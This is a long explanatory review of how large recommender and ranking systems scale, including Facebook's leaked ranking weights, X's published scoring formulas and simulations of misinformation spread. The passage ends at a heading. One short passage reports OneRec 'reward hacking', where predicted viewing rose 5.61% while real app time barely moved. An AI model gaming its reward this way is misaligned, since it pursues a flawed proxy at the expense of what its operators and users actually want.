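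Tests of Kuaishou's advertising system, GR4AD, link model size to revenue more directly. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising*, ran A/B tests with four model sizes and the same search procedure. The revenue lift over the older advertising system rose steadily from 2.13% with 0.03 billion parameters to 4.43% with 0.32 billion. With the model fixed at 0.16 billion parameters, a more thorough search also raised the lift, from 2.33% with a beam of 128 sequences to 4.21% with 1,024.

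The same paper also shows how much the lift depends on what the model learns to maximise. The lift was 1.92% before the researchers adapted the training to advertising. It rose to 4.01% after they gave more weight to valuable customers and to purchases, had the model predict the revenue from each ad, and used reinforcement learning to favour profitable ads. That increase is nearly as large as the one from making the model ten times bigger. Some of it may reflect better training methods rather than the new objective, but the size of the model doesn't explain it.

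ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has measured similar curves for TokenMixer-Large, a conventional ranking model for its Chinese app Douyin. *TokenMixer-Large* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares different sizes of the model with a simple baseline on predicting purchases. AUC, the measure of correct ordering, improved by 0.94% with 0.5 billion parameters, 1.14% with 4 billion and 1.20% with 7 billion. Going from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters thus added about a quarter of a percentage point. Larger models also needed more data. In live streaming, a model with 90 million parameters converged on 14 days of records, while one with over 2 billion needed 60 days.

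Small gains in accuracy can still be profitable. When ByteDance replaced its existing models with larger versions of TokenMixer-Large, orders in its shopping service rose by 1.66% and sales value per person by 2.98%. Live-streaming payments rose by 1.4%, and an advertiser satisfaction score rose by 2.0%.

### From lower error to changed behaviour

Accuracy gains don't translate into these outcomes at a fixed rate. In ByteDance's tests, an accuracy gain of 0.7% accompanied the 1.4% rise in live-streaming payments, while a gain half that size accompanied the 2.0% rise in the advertisers' score. The comparison is rough because the outcomes differ, but it shows that a loss curve can't be read directly as a curve of revenue or time spent. Chen and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a 0.1% reduction in loss typically raises a platform's main metrics by more than 0.5%, but they couldn't test it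 because their experiments had no live users.

In one experiment, Kuaishou's engineers had OneRec learn from its own latest recommendations rather than from those of an earlier version. The predicted rate at which people would view its videos rose by 5.61%, but actual time in the app rose by only 0.04%. The *OneRec Technical Report* attributes the gap to "slight reward hacking", meaning that the model had learned to score higher on an imperfect reward without a matching effect on viewers. A stronger optimiser is of limited use to a company if the reward poorly represents what the company wants.

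Lower error may also mean that a model better imitates the system that produced its data. People can click only on what a recommender shows them, and they favour whatever is at the top. In *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) blame such biases for the fact that a version of YouTube's PLUM with 3 billion active parameters did no better than one with 0.9 billion. They trained language models on artificial histories designed to remove the effects of position and found smooth scaling laws, but that doesn't establish what went wrong with PLUM. He and colleagues, who developed PLUM, offer the simpler explanation that their largest model had seen less than half as many examples as the next largest. Kuaishou's smooth curve, which comes from ordinary viewing records, also counts against the idea that biased data prevent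 scaling.

Results like PLUM's are rarely published. Nearly all these papers come from companies describing systems they have chosen to deploy, and a company that enlarged its recommender and gained nothing would have little reason to write about it. The published curves therefore show that scaling can improve recommenders, but not how often it does.

### Response time and cost

Companies often test larger models than they deploy. The parameter counts below are not strictly comparable, because PLUM's include only the parameters active at each step and TokenMixer-Large's leave out its lookup tables.

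| System | Sizes compared (parameters) | Result | Size in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneRec-V2 | 0.1 to 8 billion | Loss fell from 3.57 to 3.19 | 1 billion |
| PLUM | 0.1 to 3 billion | 3 billion no better than 0.9 billion | 0.9 billion |
| GR4AD | 0.03 to 0.32 billion | Revenue lift rose from 2.13% to 4.43% | 0.16 billion |
| TokenMixer-Large (shopping) | 0.5 to 7 billion | AUC gain rose from 0.94% to 1.20% | 4 billion |

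A feed has to appear almost at once, whereas a chatbot's user may wait several seconds for an answer. Kuaishou's recommender receives more than 400,000 requests a second and must answer each within half a second. GR4AD, which selects ads, answers within a tenth of a second. It searches more widely when traffic is light to make full use of its processors, so the quality of its selections varies a little with the time of day.

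Netflix avoids some of the time pressure by computing recommendations in advance, but these become outdated. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues at Netflix, a 24-hour delay reduced the score for predicting short-term engagement by 31%. The score for predicting long-term taste fell by at most 4%, even with longer delays. Netflix also has to retrain its model regularly, each time on about 2 trillion records of behaviour, and a larger model makes every retraining more expensive.

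Better engineering can relax these limits. The first version of OneRec used nearly 98% of its computation to process the viewer's history and very little to choose the video. Kuaishou's redesign, OneRec-V2, cut total computation by 94%, which made it practical to train the 8-billion-parameter model. The deployed version, with 1 billion parameters and a revised reward, increased time in the app by a further 0.47% on Kuaishou and 0.74% on Kuaishou Lite.

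### Measures of harm and benefit

These papers report prediction error, engagement, retention and revenue. None reports effects on compulsive use, regretted time, distress or polarisation. Xue and colleagues say GR4AD improved the user experience, but their evidence is that 10.17% more ads led to a conversion, such as a purchase. Conversions alone can't show whether people found the ads more useful or the system became better at finding moments when they would buy something they later regretted.

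YouTube comes somewhat closer with a metric called "Satisfaction", which PLUM raised by 0.06% for long videos and 0.39% for Shorts. The published results don't show how YouTube calculates it. *Beyond Item IDs* uses a similar-sounding metric, "satisfied views", but classes it as a measure of engagement.

Kuaishou's experiments are more informative about how the choice of reward affects what people see. When its engineers rewarded OneRec only for the predicted chance that people would view a video, one version raised watch time by 5.22% over the older system, but the number of videos viewed fell by 15.06%. The engineers warned that the extra watch time did not necessarily mean better recommendations. With the same type of model, adding the broader reward, which also counts likes and other actions, increased both watch time and the number of videos viewed, though by less than 1%.

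The closest thing to a measure of harm is how often people are shown videos from content farms, accounts that mass-produce clipped and recycled videos of uneven quality. Without suitable filters, OneRec showed people significantly more of these videos. This might be because a stronger model is better at finding videos that earn engagement, or just because the older system's safeguards were lost. Kuaishou did not separate the two explanations. Its engineers then multiplied the reward for these videos by a factor below 1 whenever their share exceeded a set level. Exposure fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app stayed about the same.

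## Facebook's changes to its ranking weights, 2018 to 2020

Facebook's engineers set the weights in its scoring formula by hand, and between 2018 and 2020 they made large changes to several of them, one by a factor of twenty. Companies usually keep such weights secret, but these became public in 2021 after Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents. The documents also include some of what Facebook's researchers found after each change, so the case is unusually direct evidence of what happens when a company changes a feed's objective.

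### From EdgeRank to "meaningful social interactions"

Around 2010, Facebook ordered its News Feed with a formula called EdgeRank, which used no machine learning. In simplified form,

priority = affinity × weight / age

Affinity estimated how much a person wanted to see updates from the poster, using a hand-written rule based on factors such as whether the two had interacted recently. The weight depended on the type of item, so a photograph might count for more than text. Dividing by age kept newer posts near the top. EdgeRank could favour photographs in general, but it could not estimate whether a particular photograph would start an argument.

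Facebook replaced EdgeRank in about 2011. In MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead*, Lars Backstrom, the engineering manager for News Feed ranking, said the new machine-learning system had up to 100,000 weights. A model learns such weights from data. By 2018, people still chose only a much shorter list of weights, one for each kind of interaction.

In January 2018 Adam Mosseri, the head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour posts from friends and family over public content, and would also favour posts that "spark conversations". He warned publishers that posts people rarely reacted to or commented on could lose the most reach. Facebook's new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), was a weighted sum of predicted interactions, adjusted for how close the user was to the poster. Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute,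 interprets that adjustment as an attempt to resist engagement optimisation, because a good model would already have learned whose posts a user responds to.

Facebook said publicly that it made the change for users' well-being, citing research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report on the leaked documents, describes a second reason. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

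| Action | Weight in 2018 | First half of 2020 | From September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Love" or "sad" reaction | 5, then 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| "Angry" reaction | 5, then 4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Reshare | 5, or 30 with added content | 1.5 | Not reported |
| Comment | 15 to 30 | Still high | Single characters no longer count |

Accounts differ slightly on what earned the full 30 points. Hagey and Horwitz describe a "significant" comment or reshare, while CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* describes one that included a photo, video or link.

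### What spread under the new formula

In tests that Facebook ran in August 2018, people spent less time on the platform, as the company had predicted. But the decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. According to one internal memo, people considered posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. In surveys that summer, though, many users said their feeds had got worse.

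The weight on reshares was part of the problem. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts. Comments were also an ambiguous signal, because a furious reply could earn a post as many points as a friendly one. According to a December 2019 report that CBS News reviewed, people who commented to complain about a post did not realise that the system would count their comments as interest and show them more posts like it.

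Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in the autumn of 2018 that divisive posts were going viral. A BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" were guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care struggled. One Polish political party told Facebook's researchers that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement.

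These people had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed depended on it for traffic, and a party may prefer to attribute its negative campaigning to an algorithm. Facebook's own tests are better evidence. The formula included a term called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's rank if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing this term for civic and health posts helped limit the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other subjects. She wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI.

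### The cuts to reshares and anger

In 2020 Facebook also cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5. The weight of a comment stayed high, and Narayanan suspects that this made divisive posts do even better.

Suppose the model gives both a recipe and a political argument a 5% chance of a like. The recipe has a 1% chance of a comment and a 3% chance of a reshare with added text, while the argument has a 6% chance of a comment and a 1% chance of such a reshare. If a like counts 1, a comment 15 and such a reshare 30, the recipe scores 1.10 and the argument 1.25. Cutting the reshare weight to 1.5 lowers the recipe's score to about 0.25 and the argument's to about 0.97, which is almost four times as high.

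*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) reports a pattern that fits this explanation, based on American users' interactions with 1,231 popular news sites from 2017 to 2020. Each time they saw a news link, people with strong political leanings were much more likely than moderates to comment, while sharing differed less. A formula that gives more weight to comments therefore gives people with strong leanings more influence over what spreads. After early 2020, the gap between the news that liberals and conservatives clicked on widened sharply, and the share of clicks going to low-quality sites rose to about 30%.

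The pandemic and an election campaign could also explain those changes. Both measures worsened after the 2018 change but then gradually improved until early 2020, even though comments and reshares still had high weights. Either Facebook's other efforts against bad content were working, or the weights mattered less than the leaked memos suggest.

The history of the angry reaction is clearer, and Merrill and Oremus (2021) reconstructed it for the Washington Post in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. In 2017, Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes. By 2019, its data scientists had confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Staff repeatedly proposed giving the angry reaction a lower weight than the other emoji reactions, but the company did not agree until September 2020, when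 it cut the weight to zero. Its data scientists then found that users were getting less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. Users were as active on Facebook as before.

Merrill and Oremus do not give the size of these effects. In the same overhaul, Facebook also raised the weights of "love" and "sad" and stopped counting single-character comments, so the change to the angry reaction may not account for the whole improvement.

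The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that "love" had received the same five-point weight as "angry" and was far more common. People clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, so "love" contributed about 25 times as many points to the ranking of posts overall. But angry reactions were concentrated on particular posts, and the weight could greatly affect how those posts ranked even if it hardly affected the average post.

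### Demoting posts that were "bad for the world"

Facebook also tried to reduce the reach of harmful posts directly, by cutting their scores. This sometimes failed because the scoring formula had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred points, but a data scientist discovered in 2019 that a few posts could score as much as a billion. Halving such a score still left the post at the top of the feed.

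In a more ambitious attempt, Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. Its engineers trained a model to predict these ratings and demoted the posts it predicted users would rate bad. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel reported the results in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (New York Times, 2020). The first version made objectionable posts less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. The engineers then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable content in the feed than the first version had, but visits and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved it.

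In this case, better prediction gave Facebook a way to reduce harm, because the classifier could identify many of the posts that users considered harmful. The company limited the classifier's effect to avoid losing visits. A Facebook spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never changed the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

After the November 2020 election, Facebook briefly gave more weight to its internal quality scores for news publishers. CNN and National Public Radio became more visible, and highly partisan pages on the left and right became less visible. Some employees wanted to keep what they called the "nicer news feed", but executives said they had always meant the change to be temporary.

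### How much sophistication the harms require

Narayanan argues that many of social media's familiar problems are "relatively direct consequences of engagement optimization". Social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but he says their expertise is useful mainly for designing the apps' interfaces. The ranking algorithms mostly find patterns in past behaviour and contain little human insight into what hooks people.

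He gives the example of advertisements showing earwax or toenail fungus. People click on ads so rarely that such an ad can succeed if one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, though it can look like the work of someone who has studied disgust. The system takes no account of everyone who leaves the page in revulsion.

The same reasoning explains what happened with MSI. If political quarrels draw comments, a model can learn this from past records without representing anger. The large weight on comments then moves the quarrels up the feed, where more people see them and reply. Publishers notice and produce more of them. This doesn't require anyone at Facebook to want the outcome, or the system to plan ahead or understand why people are arguing.

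These harms still require some capability. If a model gave every post the same chance of a comment, the weight on comments would add the same amount to every score and leave the order unchanged. A more accurate model is better at finding the posts that a badly chosen formula rewards. The leaked research therefore shows only that the models Facebook had by 2018 were accurate enough for these harms to occur. Meta and Kuaishou have since built much larger systems.

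Those models were also changing. In a description of its ranking system, Facebook (2021) said it was constantly improving its predictions, which came from neural networks using thousands of signals. Comparing the 2017 and 2020 feeds therefore mixes the effects of new weights and better models. A/B tests of the formula largely avoid this problem, because both groups can use the same models at the same time.

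An A/B test of a new ranking weight will miss most of the effect of publishers adapting to it. Both groups see posts from the same publishers, who respond to what works across Facebook as a whole. If the new weight leads newspapers to write angrier headlines, both groups will see them, so comparing the groups will not reveal most of that change.

Outside studies can also capture adaptation, though less precisely. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) used posts from a sample of the pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed. It estimated that the political share of these posts was 15.5% higher in the first year after the 2018 change than earlier trends predicted, and 22.1% higher by the fourth. (These increases are relative, so by the fourth year a predicted share of 16% would be about 19.5%.) The number of political posts hardly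 changed. Zaman and colleagues conclude that Facebook had filtered out non-political posts, but their data cover everything the pages published, whether or not Facebook showed it to anyone. More likely, pages whose non-political posts had lost their audience published fewer of them.

Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, found that in the first half of 2019, total shares of local Republican parties' posts may have doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties, even though the Democratic parties posted more often. The shift began only towards the end of 2018, however, and Reuning said that nobody could establish its cause without access to the algorithm.

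### Facebook's defence

Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, accused the Wall Street Journal of selective quotation. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) argued that the drawbacks of some of the researchers' proposals would have outweighed the benefits, so rejecting them did not mean the company ignored its research. The leaked documents are a partial record, and they contain more about problems and proposed fixes than about the drawbacks of those fixes.

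In a message to employees in October 2021 (*Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*), Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook had introduced MSI knowing that people would spend less time on the platform, and that advertisers did not want to appear beside angry content. The internal tests support his claim about time spent, but a feed can become more divisive even as people spend less time on it. Facebook was still maximising engagement in the form of comments and reshares, which it hoped would keep people coming back.

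By 2021 Facebook had partly accepted the criticism. It began testing less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts, and Backstrom told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that reactions to news declined over those years even though news pages posted as much as before, and that reactions to sports and entertainment pages did not show a similar decline. Facebook ended the policy in January 2025.

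The company's broadest defence was that a ranking change had not caused the world's divisions. Zuckerberg noted that polarisation was rising in the United States but flat or falling in many other countries where people used social media just as heavily. Most of the leaked research covers what spread on Facebook and how publishers and parties responded, so it can't show whether users came to dislike their political opponents more. Experiments during the 2020 election changed what people saw for three months but did not notably affect their political attitudes, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics.

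## X replaces its ranking model and keeps its scoring formula, 2023 to 2026

X has published the weights in its scoring formula, whereas Facebook's became public through a leak. In March 2023 the company, then named Twitter, released its weights along with much of its recommendation code. It released the code of a new system in January 2026 and the new weights that August. Between 2023 and 2026 it replaced its ranking model with a different kind of neural network, but the score is still a weighted sum of predicted actions. The weights changed too, so, as at Facebook, comparing the feeds before and after would mix the effect of the new model with that of the new weights. Researchers can separate the two effects in a simulation by changing one part of a published system and holding the rest fixed.

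### Hand-built features, 2023

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the older system before simulating it. For each request, the system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A simple statistical model, the Light Ranker, narrowed this pool. The Heavy Ranker then made the predictions for the scoring formula, using several thousand features of the user, the author, the post and past engagement. Engineers had designed many of these features by hand.

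The Heavy Ranker was a MaskNet, a network that computes a set of multipliers, the mask, for each example to strengthen some features and weaken others. A user's record of watching videos, for instance, might count for much more when the candidate is a video than when it is text. According to *Reference & Glossary*, an online guide to the code, the network had about 48 million parameters and predicted 15 kinds of engagement.

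The scoring formula gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major platform had published such a formula before. He approved of the large negative weight on signs of dislike. He was also glad that Twitter apparently did not predict how long a person would look at a post, since ranking by that measure favours trashy content that people stare at but would never share.

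### A transformer that reads the user's history, 2026

The new ranking model, Phoenix, comes from xAI, the company that develops the Grok chatbot. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) states that the company has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". Phoenix uses the user's history of likes, replies, shares and other actions to learn which posts are relevant, much as Meta's sequence models do.

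xAI calls the model "Grok-based", but this doesn't mean that a chatbot reads each post and decides who should see it. Phoenix takes its network design from Grok-1, an earlier language model, and xAI adapted that design for recommendation. A separate service, Grox, analyses what posts contain, for example to detect spam.

Phoenix scores each candidate post independently of the others in its batch. This lets X reuse scores for up to three minutes when someone refreshes the feed, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the August code. But it also means the model can't account for repetition, so X afterwards lowers the scores of additional posts from the same author and of posts that closely resemble each other.

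The table compares the two systems. Its 2026 weights come from *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), and the 2023 weight for a report comes from helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*.

| | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main inputs | Several thousand features | The user's engagement history |
| Ranking model | MaskNet | Transformer adapted from Grok-1 |
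| Score | Weighted sum | Weighted sum |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Quote (a repost with added comment) | No weight | 5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Copying the link to a post | No weight | 20 |
| Reporting a post | About −369 | −234 |

### Reading the new weights

X makes an exception to the lower reply weight when two people follow each other. It adds 15 to the reply weight on their original posts, which brings it to 20. These posts can therefore gain more from predicted replies than they would have in 2023.

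Weights are also hard to compare across actions because rare actions, such as copying a link or reporting a post, need large weights to affect the score at all. The weights apply to the predicted chance of each action, not to reports or likes already made. Some users overlooked this when they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. If Phoenix gives someone a 0.01% chance of reporting a post, the score falls by 0.0234, and a 4.7% chance of a like makes up for that.

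X has continued to adjust the weights in its scoring formula. Mick found in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December 2026 the weight on a like had risen to 0.708, and the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. Because the weight on a like grew proportionally more, the penalty for "not interested" fell from the equivalent of 86 likes to 79.

A larger change to the objective may be coming. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that in October Musk announced two changes that would make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post. In August each predicted second of viewing added only 0.004 to a post's score, so 125 seconds counted as much as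 a like predicted with certainty. Raising that weight would give more influence to viewing time, the kind of signal Narayanan had been pleased to find absent.

### What X has not released

X has published the weights in the formula, but not the live model's trained parameters, which engineers also call weights. *What's missing*, a guide to the gaps in the August release, lists other omissions, including the index Phoenix searches for candidates, the instructions given to Grox, the method for building each user's history and the advertising auction. In May, X released a small version of Phoenix, with two transformer layers, that anyone can run, but outsiders still lack the behavioural records that determine what the live model has learned.

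Narayanan considers those records more important than the code. He writes that two different algorithms trained on the same data generally behave much more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. If he is right, replacing the MaskNet may have changed the feed less than the change in technology suggests, although Phoenix also uses its data differently. xAI's description gives no figures for how much more accurate Phoenix is, and outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the published code and weights.

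### How likes can make up for missing replies

Li and Gao's argument is about the form of the score, a weighted sum, which fixes how much each action counts relative to the others. With the 2023 weights, a like counts 1/27 as much as a reply, so a post keeps the same score if its predicted chance of a reply falls by one percentage point and its predicted chance of a like rises by 27 points.

They sort actions by the effort involved. Likes and reposts take one click, often without reading, while replies and quotes require people to read and write something. The distinction comes from dual-process theory in psychology, which separates fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking. Let Q be the weighted total of predicted quick reactions, and T the weighted total of predicted replies and quotes, which they treat as thoughtful. The ordinary score is then

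S = T + Q

A large Q can compensate for a small T, which Li and Gao call "engagement fungibility". They argue that this helps unreliable sources because quick reactions make up a larger share of the engagement with those sources' posts. Among posts with equal total engagement, replies accounted for 33% of replies, reposts and quotes combined on low-credibility posts, and 46% on high-credibility posts.

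They also prove that any rule with fixed exchange rates puts posts in the same order as some weighted sum. New weights change the rates, but cannot make thoughtful engagement a condition for a high score. Their main proposal adds such a condition:

S = (T + Q) × σ((T − θ) / s)

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, reaching one half when T equals the threshold θ, and s sets how gradual the rise is. A post therefore loses most of its score if the model predicts few replies or quotes, however many likes it predicts.

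Suppose a news report has a 10% chance each of a reply, a repost and a like, while an outraged headline has a 5% chance of a reply, 60% of a repost and 50% of a like. With the 2023 weights, the report scores 1.50 and the headline 1.53. With θ at 1 and s at 0.5, the report keeps 67% of its score and the headline 34%, so the report scores 1.00 and the headline 0.52.

### Simulating the 2024 election

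To test the idea, Li and Gao used 40.3 million posts about the American election from May to November 2024, when X still ran the older algorithm. They labelled posts by the websites linked in them, using one list of unreliable sites and another of mainstream news outlets. Only 2.2% of posts received a label.

The researchers trained their own MaskNet to predict replies, reposts, likes and quotes. X's 2023 formula had no weight for quotes, so they gave quotes a weight of 2. Their simulation exposed each post in proportion to its score and then generated reactions to it. They ran it 100 times for each scoring rule on 2,500 low-credibility and 2,500 high-credibility posts, changing only the rule.

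Under the ordinary sum, low-credibility posts received less exposure than high-credibility ones. In a check on 18,884 original posts, they averaged 37% as much exposure in the simulation and 33% as much in X's real view counts, so the simulation reproduces the difference fairly well. The algorithm does not put unreliable sources ahead overall, but Li and Gao claim that these sources do better than they would if the score required thoughtful engagement.

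The table shows the change in the exposure gap, which is the average exposure of low-credibility posts minus that of high-credibility posts. "Spread" is the same comparison for the number of responses that posts draw. For scale, a post with the median score receives about 101 units of exposure. A negative number means that low-credibility posts fall relative to high-credibility ones. Because low-credibility posts already averaged less, this widens the difference between the two groups, although Li and Gao call it narrowing the gap.

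| Scoring rule | Score | Change in exposure gap | Change in spread gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | T + Q | Baseline | Baseline |
| Multiplication | T × (1 + Q) | −16.14 | −3.79 |
| Ratio penalty | (T + Q) / (1 + Q/T) | −2.63 | −0.76 |
| Threshold | (T + Q) × σ((T − 1) / 0.5) | −37.83 | −8.64 |
| Weighted sum with half the reply weight | T + Q, with a smaller T | +1.52 | +0.54 |

All these changes are statistically significant, but the size of the threshold's effect is partly an artefact of the simulation, which measures each score against the median. The threshold lowers the median, and this inflates the exposure of posts that clear the threshold. When Li and Gao held total exposure fixed, the low-credibility share fell by 5%, and by 8% with θ at 2. Their figures imply a starting share of about 44%, so a 5% fall takes it to roughly 42%.

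Even with the ratio penalty, the rule at this setting is still a weighted sum, with zero weight on likes and reposts. Ignoring the tiny constant that the original formula adds to T to avoid dividing by zero, multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by T gives T(T + Q) / (T + Q), which equals T.

### Trying 2,083 sets of weights

Every rule with fixed exchange rates is equivalent to a weighted sum, so Li and Gao could examine all such rules by varying the weights. They tried 2,083 combinations, and 74.3% moved exposure towards low-credibility posts. Only 1% moved exposure away from those posts by at least half as much as the threshold did. The best combination achieved 74.6% of the threshold's effect, but it put all the weight on quotes, which X would be unlikely to do. Among combinations that kept the order of posts close to the original, the best achieved 24.3%.

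Li and Gao conclude that changing the weights does not help, but their results support only the narrower conclusion that it can't do much more good when starting from the 2023 formula. That formula already gave replies nearly four-fifths of the total weight in the simulation, so most alternatives gave replies less, and it isn't surprising that most made matters worse. Putting all the weight on likes and reposts moved exposure towards low-credibility posts by more than a third of the threshold's effect, so a company can evidently do harm through its choice of weights.

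Setting the weights on likes and reposts to zero produced 6.9% of the threshold's effect, or about −2.6. This matches the ratio penalty's result, as expected from the algebra. Li and Gao count that result both as support for changing the form of the score and as evidence that changing the weights achieves little. The multiplication and threshold rules are better evidence that the form matters.

X's 2026 weights had little effect in the simulation. They changed the exposure gap by +0.8, with a standard error of 0.71, so the true effect could easily be zero. But the simulation may understate the effect of X's change, because its model predicts likes only about twice as often as replies, while posts in the dataset received about ten times as many likes as replies. At the dataset's average counts, likes and reposts would supply about 35% of the score under the 2023 weights and 56% under the 2026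 weights. The simulation also includes only four actions, which leaves out the heavy new weight on copying links and all the penalties.

### Whether a better ranking model changes the result

Two checks in Li and Gao's appendix come closest to testing capability. In one, they varied the ranking model and compared the average scores of low- and high-credibility posts. The multiplication rule always lowered the scores of low-credibility posts relative to high-credibility ones, and halving the reply weight always did the opposite.

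| Ranking model | Multiplication rule | Half the reply weight |
|---|---|---|
| MaskNet, 18 features | −0.35 | +0.26 |
| MaskNet, 10 account features | −0.22 | +0.10 |
| MaskNet, 8 post and time features | −0.14 | +0.17 |
| MaskNet, 3 features | −0.20 | +0.14 |
| Transformer, 18 features | −0.43 | +0.30 |

The transformer produced the largest effects, but the differences between its results and the full MaskNet's could be due to chance. The two models were about equally accurate, so comparing them tests a change of design rather than an increase in capability. The transformer was also small and read the same 18 features, whereas Phoenix reads a user's history.

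The three-feature model used only the author's follower count, the length of the text and whether it contained a link, yet both changes to the formula still worked in the same direction. The tendency Li and Gao describe evidently doesn't require a sophisticated model. The effects were larger with all 18 features, though they did not grow steadily with each added feature.

In the second check, Li and Gao trained the MaskNet on more posts and tested it on the same ones as before.

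| Posts used for training | Multiplication rule: exposure gap | Multiplication rule: spread gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | −16.1 | −3.8 |
| 2 million | −17.2 | −7.0 |
| 5 million | −19.3 | −8.1 |

They conclude that the effect of changing the rule strengthens as the ranker improves, but random variation between training runs could account for the whole trend. When they retrained the model five times with different random starting values, the change in the exposure gap ranged from −15.5 to −21.3 and the change in the spread gap from −3.8 to −9.1. Every figure in the table falls within those ranges. Their conclusion would still make sense, because a rule that depends on predicted replies should work better when those predictions are more accurate.

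The model also improved very little with five times as much data. Its AUC for replies, which measures correct ordering, rose from 0.749 to 0.755. Halving the reply weight had the same effect, +1.52, with 1 million posts as with 5 million.

Even a firm trend would show how much a better rule helps, not how much harm a stronger model does under the existing one. Measuring that harm would require comparing the exposure of low-credibility posts under the ordinary sum as the model improves, but Li and Gao do not report this comparison.

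The simulation's ranker also can't predict what a particular person will do, an ability central to X's ranker, Phoenix. Its features describe only the author, the post or the time of day, so it makes the same prediction about a given post for every viewer. Better personalisation might help X find the few people who would repost a dubious story, or the few who would write a careful reply to it, and the simulation can't show which effect would be larger.

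### What the threshold catches

Li and Gao built a placebo, a similar threshold based on likes and reposts, to test whether their original threshold works for the reason they give. If thoughtful engagement were all that mattered, the placebo should have had little effect. Its effect on the exposure gap was 12.1 smaller than the real threshold's, but still about two-thirds as large. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from mainstream outlets attracting more engagement of every kind.

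Calling replies thoughtful is also questionable, because Facebook's weight on comments rewarded quarrels. Li and Gao found that replies made up a larger share of engagement on longer posts and on posts by authors with more followers, so the threshold might also favour accounts that are already prominent. X appears to distrust some replies. In November 2026 it added labels for posts that fish for replies, and according to its description, predicted replies to such posts do not count in ranking. Mick could not confirm that the rule was active, because one switch is missing from the public code.

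The threshold does not detect false claims. Li and Gao had a language model rate 400 of the labelled posts without showing it how credible their sources were, and the threshold moved those rated misleading down slightly less than the others. They found that 851 posts with Community Notes, which are fact-checks written by X's users, likewise relied less on quick reactions than similar posts without notes. A false claim may well provoke many people to reply with corrections, which would help it clear the threshold.

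Li and Gao partly solved this problem by training a simple text classifier on the 400 rated posts and using it to lower the scores of posts that seemed misleading. With a small weight on the classifier, the combined rule moved misleading posts down more than others and kept nearly all of the threshold's effect on low-credibility sources. Four hundred posts are too few to establish how well this would work on X. Predictions of engagement would be little help in telling true claims from false ones, but a model that can interpret the claims in posts could help, and Grox already analyses posts for other purposes.

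## Experiments that reorder the feed on X

Simulations like Li and Gao's can estimate which posts a scoring rule would favour, but not how reading those posts would affect people. Since 2023 several research teams have studied this on X itself. Most used browser extensions, small programs that can record the posts X sends to someone's computer and rearrange them before they appear on screen. Some studies are audits, which compare two versions of a person's feed at the same moment. Others are field experiments, which randomly assign people to different feeds for days or months and compare the groups.

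### What engagement ranking adds

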